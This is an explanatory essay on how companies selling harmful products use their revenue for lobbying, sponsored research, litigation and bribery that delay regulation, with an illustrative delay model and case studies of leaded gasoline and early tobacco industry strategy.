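# Profits from harmful products and the political power that delays their correction

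## How sales of a harmful product can pay for delay

Companies that sell harmful products have often spent part of their income on delaying the laws, verdicts and bans that would cut their sales. Researchers know this practice best from the tobacco industry, because lawsuits put millions of its internal documents in public archives. They have since described similar conduct by makers of chemicals, processed food, alcohol and opioids, and critics now accuse social media companies and AI developers of much the same. These efforts mostly gain the companies time, so a harm that a government could have ended after ten years may continue for thirty, even with credible evidence available throughout.

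Here, a correction means a law, rule, court order, settlement or withdrawal that substantially reduces the harm a product does. The correction lag is the time from the first credible evidence of harm to the correction. Political spending is all money spent to influence correction, whether through lobbying, election money, litigation, sponsored research, front groups or public relations. The revenue loop is the cycle in which sales pay for political spending, the spending lengthens the correction lag, and the longer lag brings more sales.

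### The loop, link by link

Harmful products can be unusually profitable because somebody else pays for the damage, a cost economists call an externality. A cigarette maker does not pay for the smoker's cancer treatment, so the price of a pack does not include it, people buy more than they would at the full price, and the maker often keeps a wider margin. In *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health*, Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) argue that the families, health services and governments that do pay then have less left for everything else, including holding the company to account. As the harm grows, wealth and power shift towards the seller, and the result is what they call "policy inertia", where governments do not adopt available remedies. This is probably the closest published statement of the revenue loop, but the loop can operate even if the victims lose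 no power, as long as the seller has money and can use it to delay correction.

Threats seem to prompt companies to spend money on politics more than wealth does. Chung, Cullerton and Lacy-Nichols (2024), in *Mapping the Lobbying Footprint of Harmful Industries*, added up federal lobbying reports in the United States from 1998 to 2020. In 2020 dollars, makers of ultraprocessed food and drink spent $1.15 billion, gambling businesses $817 million, tobacco companies $755 million and alcohol companies $541 million. Tobacco lobbying passed $110 million in 1998 and fell to about $35 million the year after. Food lobbying peaked at $104 million in 2009, when the industry faced a proposed tax on sugary drinks and the American Beverage Association alone spent more than $22 million. These changes suggest that companies treat revenue as a reserve to draw on when new rules threaten them, but Chung and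 colleagues matched peaks to threats for only a few episodes and did not test the pattern across all the bills of the period.

Researchers find the next link, from spending to a longer lag, the hardest to establish. The last link, from a longer lag to more sales, is nearly automatic, but customers can stop buying a product that is still legal. Cigarette sales fell for two years after *Reader's Digest* printed "Cancer by the Carton" in 1952 (Brownell and Warner, 2009, *The Perils of Ignoring History*). A company that wants to keep selling therefore has to protect demand for its product as well as keep it legal.

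How hard a company fights a correction should depend on how much of its business the correction would take away. Brownell and Warner, who compare the tobacco and food industries, point out that reducing obesity means people eat fewer calories, which shrinks the market for food. By one estimate they cite, the American food supply grew from 3,300 calories per person per day in 1970 to 3,800 in the late 1990s, far more than most people need. A food producer can change its recipes and its range, but the industry as a whole cannot solve the problem and sell as much as before. The conflict is much milder where a company has a safer substitute ready to sell.

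Public health researchers have also mapped this loop. *Building a Systems Map* (Bertscher, Nobles and colleagues, 2024) draws on 23 online workshops with 52 academics, campaigners, former officials and staff of global organisations. The resulting map shows 64 connected elements through which the tobacco, alcohol and food industries influence health policy. Corporate wealth feeds several of the paths at once, and one participant said that "money buys access in multiple ways". The researchers excluded industry representatives, citing a conflict of interest. The map records informed opinion, and the researchers did not assess the strength of the evidence for any single connection.

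Milsom and colleagues' similar study of South African food policy, *Using System Dynamics to Understand Transnational Corporate Power in Diet-Related Non-communicable Disease*, concedes that nobody can reliably infer the effect of an intervention from such a map alone. A commentary on it, *Systems Thinking in Public Health*, points out that some of the loops are balancing rather than reinforcing. Lobbying keeps policy weak, but weak policy can also lead to public anger or international rules that push the other way. Many profitable products have been corrected, which could not have happened without such forces.

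### Where the money goes

Much of the comparative literature starts with tobacco and looks for similar behavior in other industries. Brownell and Warner call the tobacco industry's tactics a "playbook". Its companies stressed personal responsibility, paid scientists whose results raised doubt, dismissed inconvenient findings as "junk" science, promised to regulate themselves, lobbied heavily and introduced supposedly safer products. In *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues (2026) compare tobacco with the pharmaceutical, opioid, fossil fuel, food and chemical industries. They draw on an archive of more than 24 million internal documents at the University of California, San Francisco, and sort their findings into influence over science, policy and public beliefs.

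Lobbying is direct persuasion of officials and legislators. Clients pay partly for lobbyists' contacts in government. Among the lobbyists who worked for 16 of the biggest spenders in Chung and colleagues' data, 62% had been government employees and another 3% had been members of Congress. Chartres and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry fought a US Environmental Protection Agency proposal for a much lower limit on phosphine, a poisonous gas that kills insects in stored tobacco. The industry formed a lobbying group, which lobbied Congress, attended the agency's meetings and hired one of the agency's former scientists to write an article that played down the danger. The agency dropped the stricter limit. Lobbyists also pursue pre-emption, in which a higher-level law bars lower levels of government from making their own rules. Brownell and Warner report that the restaurant industry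 tried this against calorie labels on menus by persuading members of Congress to introduce a weak national bill that would have stopped states and cities from going further.

Companies can use election money to influence who holds office. US federal law bars a corporation from giving directly to a candidate for Congress, but lets it give without limit to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Chartres and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they write that US law places few restrictions on corporate donations to parties and candidates. Super PAC spending can help a friendly legislator win. The prospect of it may also deter other legislators from voting against a company's interests, even before any money is spent.

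A company can delay a rule by suing to overturn it, even if it eventually loses, because a court may suspend the rule while the case goes on. The tobacco industry almost always loses its challenges to legislation, according to Gilmore and colleagues, but defending a law can cost more than a government can afford. This can deter other governments from drafting similar rules, though nobody knows how often. "We don't know what the chilling effect is on public health legislation", said one of the academics in Bertscher and colleagues' workshops.

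Sponsored research lets a company influence the evidence on which a correction would rest. The sugar industry paid for work that named saturated fat as the main dietary cause of heart disease, which drew attention away from sugar. Withholding evidence is cheaper. Chartres and colleagues found that DuPont and 3M, the main American makers of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, held back internal studies of harmful effects for more than 20 years. Suppression hardly shows up in a budget, which is one reason a company's spending is a poor guide to the delay the company may have caused.

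A front group appears independent but takes money from an industry to argue that industry's case. The Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade body, set up a "Consumer Tax Alliance" to oppose a cigarette tax and asked brewers and other alcohol interests to provide most of the money, so that the opposition would look broad. They declined to pay that much. When the British government proposed plain packaging for cigarettes, Gilmore and colleagues counted 82 third parties with links to the tobacco industry that opposed it. A legislator who does not know about such links will overestimate how many people object.

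Companies also spend money on public relations, such as advertising campaigns about an issue, pledges of self-regulation and arguments for journalists to repeat. Different industries can use the same arguments. The review *Taxation of tobacco, alcohol, and sugar-sweetened beverages* reports that companies opposing tobacco taxes most often said the taxes fall hardest on the poor, encourage smuggling and destroy jobs, and that sellers of alcohol and sugary drinks use very similar tactics.

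Some of this similarity exists because food companies inherited tactics from tobacco companies. At times between 1960 and 2010, Nabisco, Kraft–General Foods and other very large food makers belonged to one of two cigarette companies, R.J. Reynolds or Philip Morris. Philip Morris put tobacco executives into General Foods when it bought the company in 1985. The six industries therefore did not all discover independently which tactics work.

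Of these channels, only lobbying and election money have a long public record under US federal disclosure law, and the lobbying figures have large gaps. Only about half of the companies with the largest market shares appear in Chung and colleagues' data as lobbying directly (14 of 26 in tobacco, 15 of 25 in alcohol, 36 of 70 in food). Some of the rest may stay out of politics. Others pay a trade association or a think tank, or send the chief executive, who gets a meeting more easily than a lobbyist. Because of these gaps, and because the study left out political donations, any total for political spending is a minimum.

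### A model of delay

The following model was made for this text, not taken from a study, and its numbers only illustrate how the problem works.

Suppose that correction would take *T* years if nobody opposed it, and that each year of political spending adds *d* years of delay. The company spends in every year of the lag, so over a lag of *L* years it adds *dL* years. The whole lag is the unopposed time plus the added time:

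*L* = *T* + *dL*, and therefore *L* = *T*/(1 − *d*).

One can also get there by following the money around the loop. Spending during the original *T* years adds *dT* years. The product stays on sale during those years, its sales pay for more spending, and this adds a further *d*²*T* years, and so on. The series *T*(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*) as long as *d* is below 1. With *T* = 10:

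| Delay added by each year of spending (*d*) | Correction arrives after | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | none |
| 0.2 | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 50 years | 40 years |
| 0.9 | 100 years | 90 years |
| 1 | never | without limit |

The table shows that the same increase in *d* adds far more delay when *d* is already high. Raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 delays the correction by less than a year and a half, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 delays it by fifty years. At *d* = 1, each year of spending delays the correction by another full year, so it never comes. This is the extreme case of entrenchment, in which a firm's political power grows fast enough that correction never arrives or arrives too late to matter.

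The model oversimplifies in at least one important way by holding *d* fixed. A dollar spent on creating doubt probably buys less delay once evidence has accumulated and victims have found lawyers, so *d* should fall over time. But *d* could also rise if spending grows with the company, a possibility that matters most for fast-growing firms run by AI systems.

If a harmful product earns $1 billion a year in profit, six more months on the market bring in $500 million. If $50 million of political spending buys those six months, it returns ten times its cost. The company would break even if the spending delayed correction by about 18 days, or if it had a one-in-ten chance of delaying it by six months. The spending can therefore make financial sense for the company even when it will probably fail. This calculation leaves out the harm to people during the delay. Statistical studies are needed to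 determine how close real lobbying comes to such returns.

In an industry with many sellers, each has less reason to pay for delay, because it benefits whether or not it paid. If the same $1 billion is split among ten equal companies, six months of delay is worth $50 million to each, so a company that bears the whole cost alone only breaks even. This suggests that concentrated industries will fight harder for delay, and that scattered ones will act through trade associations if at all. The lobbying data fit this loosely at best. Two companies, Altria and Philip Morris International, account for about 60% of tobacco lobbying, and tobacco associations for only 5%. But associations account for just 14% of spending in gambling, where it takes more than 30 organisations to make up half the total, and 43% in alcohol, which is much more concentrated by this measure.

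### Why a long lag does not prove the loop

Added delay is the part of a correction lag that would not have occurred without the political spending. In the model it is *dL*, so *d* is the share of the lag that the company caused. An observer sees only *L*, which is not enough to determine *d*. A lag of 50 years could consist of an unopposed time of 10 years with *d* at 0.8, in which case the spending caused 40 of the 50 years. It could also consist of an unopposed time of 40 years with *d* at 0.2, in which case the spending caused 10. The company could also have spent heavily and caused no delay at all.

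The unopposed time might be long for many reasons. Some diseases take decades to appear, and scientists may honestly disagree in the meantime. A product may have no good substitute. Its users may like it, and they vote. Legislatures and courts are slow with everything. *Big Food, Food Systems, and Global Health* lists late recognition of the burden of obesity in poorer countries as one cause of inaction on food, alongside the power of vested interests. Ralston, Godziewski and Brooks (2023), in *Reconceptualising the commercial determinants of health*, argue that research on harmful industries concentrates on what companies do and tends to overlook the political institutions that shape corporate power. That seems right, and it matters for the size of *d* because the same campaign may stop a bill in a legislature with many veto points and barely slow it in another.

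These rival causes of delay can't simply be subtracted, because a company can contribute to them. It can pay for research that prolongs the scientific disagreement, advertise to keep demand up, and withhold a substitute. Some of the delay that looks innocent may therefore be the company's doing. It is just as easy to blame the company for too much, since even honest doubts about the evidence look suspicious once its letters are public.

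The length of the lag depends on which event it is measured from. By 1961 DuPont's toxicologists knew that PFAS could enlarge the livers of rats. In 1980 DuPont and 3M learned that two of eight employees who had been pregnant while working at DuPont had children born with eye or facial defects. American makers phased out PFOA, one of the main PFAS, in 2015. The lag is 54 years from the rat studies and 35 from the birth defects. Neither finding was public at the time, so the lag would be shorter still if measured from when regulators learned of the harm.

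Internal documents can show that executives meant to delay a rule and how much they spent trying, but they are much weaker evidence that the spending worked. In the phosphine case, the agency retreated after a campaign to make it do so, which suggests that the campaign had an effect, but the agency might have retreated anyway. Consultants and lobbyists also have a strong incentive to tell their clients that the money worked. Nor can the literature show how often these tactics fail, because of how cases come to be studied. Archives fill up when companies lose lawsuits, and researchers pick industries that did great harm over a long time, so a company that used all the same tactics and lost within two years leaves little to study.

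The resulting uncertainty is large even for tobacco, the best-documented case. Brownell and Warner put American deaths from smoking between 1954 and 2009 at about 16 million and ask how many an honest industry would have prevented. "No one knows how many", they write, and offer three million, five million or seven million as possibilities. Any of these would be a catastrophe, but the highest is more than twice the lowest because it is not known what would have happened without the campaign.

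Some cases offer better evidence. If a court suspends a rule that later takes effect unchanged, the dates in the court's records show how long that lawsuit delayed it. Two countries or states with the same product and the same science, but different amounts of industry money, provide a rough experiment. So does an industry that stops resisting partway through, if correction then comes quickly and nothing else changed at the same time.

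Comparing leaded gasoline, tobacco, chlorofluorocarbons (the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer), social media and AI companies means asking the same four questions of each. What did the product earn? What did its sellers spend on defending it? How much delay can be shown to result from that spending? What ended the delay, or could end it where the product is still on sale? Accounts and disclosure reports usually contain some information on earnings and partial information on spending. Estimating the delay requires judging what would have happened without the spending, and for several of these products the estimate is a wide range.

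## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 2021

Around 1920, car makers wanted engines that compressed fuel harder before burning it, to get more power. Gasoline tended to burn too early in these engines, which wasted power, damaged the engine and made a sound called knocking. On December 9, 1921, Thomas Midgley's group at the General Motors research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound, to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking. Leaded gasoline remained on sale somewhere in the world for the next hundred years, although doctors had known since antiquity that lead is poisonous.

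### A cheap additive and an early scandal

According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on the companies' letters and memos, lead was cheap but not technically the best additive Midgley's group had found. A penny's worth treated a gallon. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could capture 20% of the gasoline market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

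Scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale privately warned General Motors of the danger, and the US Public Health Service asked whether leaded gasoline might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied in December 1922 that the company had considered the matter very seriously, but that nobody had yet collected any experimental data. Sales began two months later. In August 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey (now part of ExxonMobil) set up the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive, together with DuPont, which owned part of General Motors.

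That October, workers who made the compound at Standard's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five of them died within a week. Kovarik puts the eventual toll at seven dead in Bayway, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The companies answered that the pure compound was dangerous to make but the diluted fuel was safe to burn. The workers' deaths didn't show whether the fuel was safe, because that depended on how small amounts of lead from millions of cars would affect the public over years, which still had to be studied.

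The companies influenced most of the early evidence on that question. The US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded fuel under a contract that let General Motors control the results and when they were released. The bureau published its report four days after the Bayway poisonings reached the newspapers, and called the danger to the public "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* then endorsed the fuel's "complete safety". In a 2026 essay, the historian David Rosner recalls that its author, Emery Hayhurst, sat on the journal's editorial committee and was an undisclosed consultant to the manufacturers. Rosner and Gerald Markowitz had published this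 research in 1985. Rosner also testifies for plaintiffs in pollution lawsuits, but the journal checked its own archive at the time of the research and confirmed that Hayhurst could have placed the editorial.

In May 1925 the Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, called more than 100 industry and health representatives to a conference in Washington. The companies mainly argued that they had no substitute. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the lead additive "a gift from heaven". The organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have found safer additives, but dropped this plan at the last minute and closed the conference after one day.

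A committee of six medical experts then had a few months to reach a conclusion. It reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers, some of whom had damaged red blood cells but none of whom had obvious lead poisoning. It judged the general public's exposure from a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Ethyl had run that engine for only 1,000 hours, and an engine can't keep storing lead indefinitely. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It added that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

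### Kehoe's rule

The government let it lapse, and the lead industry paid for the research that followed. Robert Kehoe did most of it while serving as a professor of physiology at the University of Cincinnati, director of its Kettering Laboratory and medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. He taught that people naturally absorb lead and can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He had human subjects eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months and sometimes years, and set the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors still used these figures to diagnose lead poisoning around 1970.

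This theory came with a rule about proof, which Kovarik calls part of the "Kehoe paradigm". The additive would stay on sale until its critics proved that it harmed the public. Under such a rule, the product stays on sale whether a study finds no harm or is never carried out. A company that pays for nearly all the research therefore gains when little of it is done.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the harm is real and each independent study has a one-in-five chance of detecting it. If ten laboratories each carry out a study, the chance that at least one finds the harm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only one laboratory does, the chance falls to 20% without anyone falsifying anything. If the rule had instead required Ethyl to prove its additive safe before selling it, the same shortage of research would have kept lead out of gasoline.

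Whoever pays for a study can also influence what the researchers compare. Kehoe assumed that the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural because everyone carried some, but his subjects lived among lead pipes, lead paint and car exhaust. The review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimated pre-industrial blood lead level of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. Kehoe's adult threshold was about 5,000 times that level.

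The industry also tried to discourage independent work. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research money. When he refused it, they threatened to sue him, and the research did not continue. A Public Health Service official later said that it was "extremely unusual in medical research" for a single small group to do all the work on a subject.

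It is unclear how much Ethyl paid Kehoe's laboratory, as Kovarik gives no figure. He writes that within a decade the profits from leaded gasoline were ten times Midgley's forecast of $36 million a year, and that they reached billions by the 1950s, but he cites no source for either claim. The first looks high. At three cents a gallon, a profit of $360 million a year would need sales of 12 billion gallons, twice the entire market Midgley had assumed in 1923. Even if profits had only matched Midgley's forecast, research would have been cheap protection. A laboratory costing $1 million a year, a figure chosen only for scale, would have taken less than 3% of the profit. Tobacco companies later made sponsored research a central part of their defence.

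### Patterson and the Senate hearings

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while trying to work out the age of the Earth from meteorites, in which uranium decays into lead. He found that lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair was getting into his samples. He developed strict controls to keep it out, which allowed him to see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural background.

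In 1965 Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and argued that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, thought it was badly wrong and that the journal should print it so others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding because of his stand, and oil industry employees on the institute's board of visitors pressed his dean to dismiss him. He found other backers, and his later work on polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed that most of the lead was recent.

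Kehoe and Patterson both testified in June 1966 before a Senate panel chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe told the senators that his research had given "definitive results" and that leaded gasoline was not a public health problem. Patterson said that health agencies violated their duties when they joined with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. The hearing did not lead Congress to ban the additive. Patterson had measured exposure and inferred illness from it without examining patients. But he had undermined the claim that modern lead levels were natural, on which much of Kehoe's reassurance depended. From then on, officials had a second source of evidence.

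### The catalytic converter and the courts

The Clean Air Act of December 1970 required car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 90%, but set no such requirement for lead. General Motors decided that the best way to comply was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system whose platinum surfaces turn these gases into less harmful ones. Because lead ruins the platinum, General Motors, which had introduced leaded gasoline, now needed the oil companies to remove the lead.

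General Motors could make this change without losing money on lead, because it and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl to a small Virginia paper company in 1962. By then General Motors had been working on converters for at least four years. Kovarik cites no document that gives its reasons for selling, so it is unclear whether it did so because it expected lead to decline. The sale separated General Motors' interests from Ethyl's. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved against lead, Ethyl and DuPont were still fighting, while General Motors, the largest American car maker, had a commercial reason to want unleaded fuel.

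The EPA announced in 1973 that refiners would have to cut the lead in their gasoline in steps, from an average of 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 in 1979. Ethyl sued, and late in 1974 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious". In March 1976 the full court reversed the panel in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* and held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary, so the agency could act without proof of actual harm. Ethyl could no longer use Kehoe's rule as a legal defence, because gaps in the evidence were not enough on their own to keep its product on the market.

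Meanwhile, new cars with converters had gone on sale, and filling stations were installing pumps for the unleaded fuel they needed. As drivers replaced their old cars, leaded fuel's share of sales fell to 40% by 1985. Regulation eliminated most of the rest. The EPA lowered its limit on lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. A final ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996, when leaded fuel made up 0.6% of sales. The ban exempted aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery and boats. The European Community banned most leaded gasoline in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

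The catalytic converter made General Motors a powerful ally in the correction because new cars fitted with it needed unleaded fuel, but it gave the company no particular reason to care what went into old cars. The EPA needed the health evidence and the court's ruling to get lead out of the remaining fuel.

### Innospec and the "Lead Defense Fund"

As rich countries gave up leaded fuel, the remaining sales moved to poorer ones. By 2001 the only major manufacturer of tetraethyl lead was Innospec, then called Octel, which had a plant at Ellesmere Port in England. Its four main customers for the additive from about 2000 were Iran, South Africa, Venezuela and Indonesia, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (2014). Courts and regulators later exposed the company's bribery, and their records link income from a harmful product to payments for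 delaying its phase-out more directly than any surviving records about Ethyl.

On March 18, 2010, Innospec pleaded guilty in Washington to charges that included bribing Iraqi oil ministry officials and defrauding the United Nations, while its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London to bribing officials in Indonesia. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) put the illicit payments at $6.3 million, with another $2.9 million promised. The contracts obtained brought in $176.7 million in revenue and $60.1 million in profit, or about $9.50 of profit for every dollar of bribes paid. Innospec would presumably have made some of these sales anyway, so the true return on the bribes was lower. The profit margins help explain why the company paid them. Based on figures in the SEC's complaint, profit was 44% of revenue on the Indonesian contracts and 50% on five contracts with Iraq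 under the United Nations Oil for Food Program.

Innospec's bribery in Indonesia worked much like a sales commission on lead. For 2000 and 2001, the company agreed to pay a senior energy official $40 a tonne if orders passed 4,000 tonnes and $50 a tonne if they passed 5,000. It owed him $261,055 for the first year and $294,970 for the second, which at $50 a tonne implies orders of about 5,200 and 5,900 tonnes. The official therefore earned more the longer Indonesia kept using lead and the more it bought. Innospec booked one of the payments as "legal fees". It also sent $700,000 over the two years to a Swiss bank account in return for all the business of Pertamina, the state oil company, until 2003. In a later complaint against Paul Jennings, a former chief executive, the SEC (2011) alleged that staff had several names for the bribery, including "the Lead Defense Fund".

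The price of these favours seems to have risen towards the end. In January 2005 Innospec agreed to pay $300,000, meant for a Pertamina official, for an order of 446.4 tonnes. That is about $670 a tonne, compared with roughly $130 a tonne for the tonnage fee and the Swiss payment for 2000 combined. The increase fits the idea that each dollar buys less delay as a correction approaches, though two data points are weak evidence.

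Innospec paid bribes to win orders and also, by its own admission, to stop Indonesia from outlawing the additive, as Evans (2010) reported in *Chemical firm Innospec admits bribing foreign officials*. Indonesia was planning to go unleaded while the bribes were being paid, and needed no more of the additive after 2005. Vitou and Kovalevsky (2014), in *Supersize me*, published the remarks of Judge Goymer when he sentenced four Innospec executives. He said that the company wanted to prolong the trade for the profits and to gain time to develop an alternative. He accepted that Indonesia could not have switched overnight, but called its late switch "a direct consequence of the actions of the company". This is an unusually firm finding of cause, and the judge made it after sitting through a trial of about three months. He did not say how long the bribes had delayed the switch, and the jury did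 not need to decide that.

He also could not say how much was spent on bribes, because some of the payments to agents were for legitimate work. The Court of Appeal put sales of the additive to Indonesia at just over $170 million in the relevant period and agents' commissions at $11.7 million, an unknown share of which went to bribes. The SEC counted only contracts that it tied to bribes, which came to $48.6 million in revenue and $2.9 million in payments.

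In Iraq, Innospec mostly paid to win and keep contracts rather than to delay a ban, but one payment was meant to keep out a substitute. In 2006 the oil ministry planned a field trial of MMT, a rival additive based on manganese, and Innospec gave its agent $155,000 to make sure the trial failed. The agent reported that it had failed "against all odds", and Iraq did not adopt MMT. The SEC later alleged that he had kept some or all of the money, so MMT may have failed on its merits, or he may have arranged the failure for less than he was paid.

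The penalties were smaller than the profits. Innospec's settlement with the American and British authorities came to $40.2 million, including $2.2 million for unrelated sales to Cuba. The SEC waived most of the $60.1 million it could have claimed because the company could not afford to pay. Three executives went to prison for terms that, after an appeal, ranged from 18 months to three years, and a fourth received a suspended sentence. The Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd* reports that Indonesian courts later jailed a former Pertamina director for five years and the owner of Innospec's local agency for three.

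### What the lead did

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. They used blood samples that a national health survey took from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No such survey exists for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead for each year from 1940 to 1975 from the relationship between children's blood lead and the country's use of leaded gasoline between 1976 and 1993. They then divided each birth cohort into seven bands of blood lead, multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss that earlier international studies associate with it, and added up the results.

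More than 170 million people are estimated to have had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. Those born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most IQ points, an average of 5.9 each.

The total covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, though gasoline was the main one for most of the period. The estimates for years before 1976 are extrapolated, and children's contact with lead paint was also declining in the years used to fit the extrapolation, so some of the effect attributed to gasoline may be due to paint. But the total leaves out people born before 1940, anyone who had died by 2015, every other country, and every harm except lost IQ. A 1985 EPA study estimated that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out, according to Type Investigations (2000).

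The cohort figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm done by a year of delay. About 20.8 million Americans born from 1966 to 1970 were alive in 2015. They had lost an average of 5.9 IQ points each, or about 123 million in total and nearly 25 million per birth year. A ban would have prevented only the loss caused by gasoline, and children would still have been exposed to old lead in the soil. Even so, American children probably lost millions of IQ points for each added year of delay near the peak.

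### How much of the delay the money bought

The cut of 1986 came 62 years after the deaths of 1924. The delay that is easiest to attribute is also the shortest. Ethyl's lawsuit kept the EPA's rule set aside for about 15 months, from late 1974 to March 1976. Car makers still sold cars that needed unleaded fuel during that time. In Indonesia the link between money and delay is just as clear, but the length of the delay is unknown.

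Documents from the 1920s tie industry money to specific evidence when it mattered most. Three governments had already begun a correction by banning leaded gasoline, but it was then reversed. General Motors controlled the release of the animal study, a paid consultant wrote the reassuring editorial, and Ethyl's laboratory supplied the committee's estimate of public exposure. An honest estimate of how much lead came out of exhaust pipes might have changed the committee's answer.

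It might also have made no difference, because the science was weak. The committee looked for ordinary lead poisoning in adults, and nobody in 1926 could have measured a loss of a few IQ points in children. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of such losses at relatively low exposure to 1979. But the EPA issued its rule in 1973, so regulators did not have to wait for that evidence. The industry had also helped to keep the science weak, as its treatment of Byers shows.

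The lack of an accepted substitute is the most disputed cause. Kovarik argues that it was a pretence. Alcohol mixed into gasoline at 10 to 20% prevented knock as well as lead did, drivers in other countries already used such blends, and Midgley had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. Months after telling the conference that no alternative existed, Howard wrote to General Motors that Standard's own benzene blend was equal or superior to leaded fuel. Yet a 1986 textbook on lead poisoning still stated that nobody had found a cost-effective alternative, and Rosner and Markowitz, who were critics of the industry, wrote in 1989 that lead had made the modern car possible.

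This disagreement is partly about whether a substitute existed and partly about whether it could have supplied the whole country. Alcohol looks competitive on price. Ford reported in 1925 that it cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, so the alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost between one and four cents, less the value of the gasoline it replaced. Ford was a rival of General Motors and may have been optimistic. Supply looks more difficult, because a 10% blend for the whole market, at the size Midgley assumed, would have taken 600 million gallons of alcohol a year. Even if the companies had been candid, refiners would probably have needed some years to get rid of lead, but far fewer than sixty. DuPont's later change of position on chlorofluorocarbons raises the same question of how much depends on having a substitute ready to sell.

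Industry money probably mattered most between 1926, when the committee asked for further investigation, and 1961, when a Public Health Service survey found high levels of lead in the air of Los Angeles, Cincinnati and Philadelphia. Ethyl's support for Kehoe made it easy for the government to leave the subject to him, but the government chose to do so and could have paid for independent research at any time. None of the lawyers who went to court over the EPA's rule in 1974 knew that the country had already had this argument in the 1920s. Independent measurements in the 1930s might have brought the correction forward by two or three decades, or they might have led only to another committee, because no rich industry yet supported unleaded fuel.

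## Tobacco in the United States, 1953 to the present

In 1950 doctors in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the suspicion that smoking causes lung cancer to a 1939 paper by two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, but the 1950 studies had proper comparison groups. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only two of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results from American hospitals. These studies could not rule out every other difference between the groups as an explanation, but they were credible evidence of harm, so the correction lag for cigarettes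 is best measured from 1950.

### The strategy of 1953–54

Cigarette sales were already falling in late 1953, when Wynder and Graham reported that 44% of the mice they painted with cigarette tar had developed cancer. That December the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. He persuaded them to support science and use it to sow doubt, rather than shun it.

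Brownell and Warner recount that the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers on January 4, 1954. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave scientists roughly $300 million over four decades. One of its first recruits was Robert Hockett, former scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

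Ethyl had protected leaded gasoline by paying for nearly all the research on it. The cigarette companies could not do that, because independent scientists had already found that smoking was harmful, so they tried to make the question look open. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. Much of the research the companies paid for was competent, but little of it tested whether smoking causes cancer. Funding this research let them say for decades that scientists were still investigating.

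Tobacco companies could hire individual experts for small sums. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes a Philip Morris memo requesting $6,000 for J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor, to write a report refuting claims that Marlboro advertising was aimed at children. Boddewyn agreed to testify before a parliamentary committee in New Zealand for $10,000 plus travel.

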